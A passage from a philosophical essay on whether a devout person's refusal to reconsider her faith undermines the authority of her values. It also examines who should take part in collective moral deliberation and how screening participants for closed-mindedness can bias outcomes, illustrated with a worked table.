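One could let Hannah have whatever values she likes and require openness only of people who want authority over others. Gloor, in *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, separates a person's life goals from how she responds to people who don't share them. An athlete can train for a marathon runner's body while knowing that others would rather be sprinters. She doesn't have to justify her choice to them, but if she wanted to ban sprinting, we would expect her to hear them out first.

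This explains why Hannah's refusal seems harmless and the theocratic ruler's doesn't, but it doesn't answer the original question of whose stable values are really their own. It helps us decide whom to trust with power, and even there openness may not matter most. A closed-minded pope who leaves people alone would be a safer ruler than an open-minded Caligula. The line between Hannah and the ruler is also hard to draw, because she has some power over the children she teaches and may be teaching them not to read the books.

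A theorist could instead admit that the openness condition expresses a value of her own. She would then describe what Hannah would want if Hannah knew more and weighed arguments well, and explain why she thinks that matters, without claiming to have discovered Hannah's real values. Hannah could treat this idealized Hannah as an adviser and decide how far to trust her. Similarly, a man who learned that his idealized self would be a villain wouldn't have to become one. He would know something alarming about himself and still have to decide how to respond.

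This reply seems right for any part of the condition that requires more than accurate information. But a theorist who gives it can no longer tell a well-informed dogmatist that he is mistaken by his own standards. She must also abandon the idea that idealized values have authority over a person whether or not he accepts that authority, which was much of their appeal.

### Whether the reformed Hannah speaks for Hannah

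Suppose Hannah agrees that her faith should depend on the facts. A better-informed Hannah then speaks for her, and she may not recognize herself in that woman. In a review of a paper by the philosopher Connie Rosati, Norlin (1995) sets out Rosati's two objections to giving such an adviser authority.

In the first example, a woman freely points out her friends' faults. To understand how much this hurts them, an informed version of her would have to sympathize with them. But the actual woman may have no such sympathy and may not care what her informed self wants. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate doesn't have to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of them who loves chocolate would.

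Hannah could dismiss her informed self in the same way, but whether she should depends on why they differ. She has a reason to care if the informed Hannah stopped praying because she knows that nobody is listening. But if the informed Hannah stopped because ten years among clever sceptics made prayer embarrassing, the case is more like the chocolate lover's.

Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers Rosati by counting a person's ideals as part of what motivates her. This helps in the case of a tactless woman who wishes she were kinder, since a kind adviser is closer to who she wants to be. But it makes Hannah's case harder, because her ideal is to be someone who never reopened the question.

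Rosati's second objection is that some lives suit only certain kinds of people. To compare a life of sympathetic attention to others with one of resolute obtuseness, an adviser would have to appreciate both fully. Rosati thinks anyone who could do that would have no personality left on which to base a preference. Norlin replies that Rosati has shown only that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not that one couldn't exist.

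Before he defended informed desires against Enoch, Sobel had called accounts based on full information unworkable. His examples in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) include the first kiss, since someone who has tried many possible first kisses cannot experience another as someone who has never kissed anyone would. If an adviser samples possible lives one after another, it brings too much experience to the later ones. If it forgets each life before starting the next, its verdicts may contradict each other. Gwern answers that this matters only if the adviser must never make a mistake, and that no moral system could meet that standard.

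That is a fair answer for most choices, since people choose careers and cities based on much rougher comparisons. It works less well for Hannah. An adviser that has worked through every objection to her faith can't experience what it is like never to have considered them. If it forgets the objections, it can share her experience but can no longer judge whether her faith is true. So an adviser that remembers them is a poor judge of the undoubting faithfulness she prizes, though it may be an excellent judge of whether there is a God.

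A more modest adviser would avoid some of these problems. Norlin suggests that Rosati might accept an account on which a person knows everything she is capable of knowing. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that what your fully informed self could reasonably want you to want is limited by what it could reliably convey to you. Hannah could then ignore advice that no human being could understand, but she would have less excuse for ignoring what her friend could explain over a few evenings.

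### Choosing one's own way of reflecting

Hannah might accept all this and still claim the right to decide how much to reconsider. Gloor defends some of this freedom. People with a conservative reflection strategy protect convictions they already have, while people with an open-minded one try to learn as much as possible before forming any. Gloor thinks neither strategy is best for everyone, although the extreme versions suit almost nobody.

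Gloor imagines an ideal place to reflect, such as a comfortable mansion on a lake, with a superintelligent adviser and the means to run experiments on simulated copies of oneself. The experiments could show a person what she would have valued if she had read the same philosophers in a different order. Even there, she would have to decide whom to invite, whether to alter her own mind, and when to stop reflecting. If she may use her existing convictions to settle these unfamiliar questions, it is hard to see why she may not also use them to decide how to live. She might also lose centuries to simulated pleasures, or encounter an argument that persuades people by exploiting a quirk of the human mind.

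These are good reasons not to demand complete openness. But Gloor also thinks open-minded reflection is clearly right for someone who doesn't yet understand the alternatives. One good reason to form convictions early is that you understand the alternatives well enough to pass an "ideological Turing test", which means stating your opponents' views so well that they would take you for one of them. Another is that your views feel too important to expose to unwanted change.

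Anyone who treasures a belief can give the second reason, including the theocratic ruler. The first is harder to abuse because it takes work to satisfy. At present, Hannah doesn't know what she is refusing. If she could argue for atheism as an atheist would and then refused more books, her refusal would resemble the elder brother's refusal of his cousin's tenth letter.

Someone can hold a conviction of this kind and still be open to revising it. A commenter worried that he could form one only by preventing himself from ever changing his mind. Gloor replied that a conviction is little more than being very confident that one won't change one's mind. A person can guard against changes she wouldn't endorse while staying open to changes she would endorse but thinks unlikely.

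### Who should take part in shared deliberation

So far the question has been what Hannah should do about her own values. Some writers hope that humanity will deliberate together before it does anything irreversible with very powerful technology. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, uses "viatopia" for a society that could guide itself towards the best outcomes, whatever they are. Such a society would probably let many moral views flourish, keep many futures possible, and make major decisions through thoughtful reflection. These aims could conflict, since some moral views can flourish only where people don't reflect on them.

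Giving every living person an equal say is the obvious starting point, and it is fair. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* gives further reasons for it. If there is a moral truth, a wider range of views makes someone more likely to find it. If there isn't, principles that survive criticism from many sides should at least be widely acceptable. People who still disagree can trade. For example, both sides could get nearly everything they want if those who want a familiar kind of utopia had the Milky Way and those who want as much happiness as possible, however strange its form, had the other galaxies.

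According to the essay, these reasons may not extend to fanatics, who want to fix their present values permanently and silence anyone who disagrees. Including them might make it harder to find the truth. They also make poor trading partners. People who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom could share a society that was both blissful and wise, but no arrangement could satisfy both Nazis and Jews. A fanatic may regard any compromise as betrayal, and may object even to what happens in distant galaxies because he considers happy beings of the wrong kind an abomination wherever they live.

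These arguments count strongly against giving fanatics power, but less against letting them speak. A fanatic who explains why he hates a proposal doesn't stop anyone else from discovering the truth, and he may notice something its supporters missed. He does damage when he can end the discussion or veto a bargain between other people. The essay allows for this difference, noting that a process could include many voices while limiting which outcomes are permissible. It also warns that trying to disempower fanatics no matter the consequences would itself risk conflict.

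So it may be enough to forbid certain actions, such as silencing other participants or making irreversible decisions. Such a rule would constrain a fanatic without anyone having to establish how closed his mind was. Hannah could take part under it without treating her faith as open to revision. The rule wouldn't stop a large, disciplined group of dogmatists from winning votes, so majorities would also have to be barred from choosing some outcomes.

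### Whether people would reflect and converge

Who takes part in reflection would matter less if everyone who reflected well ended up with the same values. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that they would. People today agree that health and wealth are good, but partly because both are useful for almost any purpose. Agreement can also come from pressure. The Mormon Church defended polygamy until the American government put heavy pressure on it. In 1890 its president received a revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and their values may diverge as they do more. Two walkers who set off from the same spot in different directions are still close together after ten metres, but may be very far apart after 100 miles.

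Their main argument is a dilemma. If there is an objective moral truth, it would probably strike most people as strange, so they might believe it without acting on it. If believing it would make them act, they might prefer not to learn it. If there is no such truth, people will start from different attitudes and resolve conflicts between those attitudes differently. Even two people who wanted to create as much pleasure as possible might disagree about which experiences were most pleasant.

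The first half of this is speculative, since nobody knows how strange the truth would be. The second half seems right, at least for idealizing subjectivists, and it fits Freivogel's simulations of reflective equilibrium.

Many people might not want to reflect on the good. MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that most would find the idea confusing, expect reflection to leave their views unchanged, or see their reflective selves as undesirably alien. Others would accept only reflection that took their starting point for granted, much as politicians choose advisers who share their outlook. Patient explanation might not help if the idea were as foreign to them as online privacy would be to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC.

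They cite no survey for this, and they may underestimate how curious people are about their own values. But if they are right, Hannah is fairly typical. A rule that admitted only people willing to reconsider everything would then exclude most of humanity, and few of the people it excluded would be fanatics.

### "Closed-minded" as a name for opponents

Anyone who expects all reflective people to agree can tell every critic that an open-minded person would have been persuaded by now, just as some Marxists attributed objections to bourgeois consciousness. But if reflective people may well reach very different views, continued disagreement is only weak evidence of a closed mind.

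The label "fanatic" can also spread further than anyone intends. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* distinguishes fanaticism from strong conviction. But to illustrate how much fanatics forbid, it lists things that many religious fundamentalists oppose, including abortion and euthanasia as well as music and the Smurfs. Many people oppose abortion or euthanasia after long thought, and a hasty reader might count them all as fanatics.

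Even honest examiners could do a great deal of damage. Suppose a panel screens 1,000 people for closed-mindedness before a vote. Half of them agree with the panel and half don't, and a tenth of each half are closed-minded. Like most of us, the examiners look harder for bad reasoning in people they disagree with.

| Group | Number | Share excluded | Number excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-minded opponents | 50 | 80% | 40 |
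| Open-minded opponents | 450 | 20% | 90 |
| Closed-minded allies | 50 | 40% | 20 |
| Open-minded allies | 450 | 2% | 9 |

The panel excludes 159 people, 99 of whom are open-minded. Among those who remain, its allies outnumber its opponents 471 to 370, so an even split has become a 56% majority. The examiners may take this as a sign that open-minded people tend to agree with them.

According to the essay, people can also make the opposite mistake of becoming so afraid of seeming intolerant that they stop criticizing brutal practices. Some creeds are closed-minded, and critics should be free to say so. But using that accusation as a reason to take away someone's vote is riskier.

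If a panel must judge how open people's minds are, half of its members should come from the other side, and it should test its allies just as hard. It would do better to judge conduct where it can, because it is much easier to establish whether a man jailed his critics than whether a good argument would have changed his mind. Judged by her conduct, Hannah could argue for her view, lose the vote, and return to her church.
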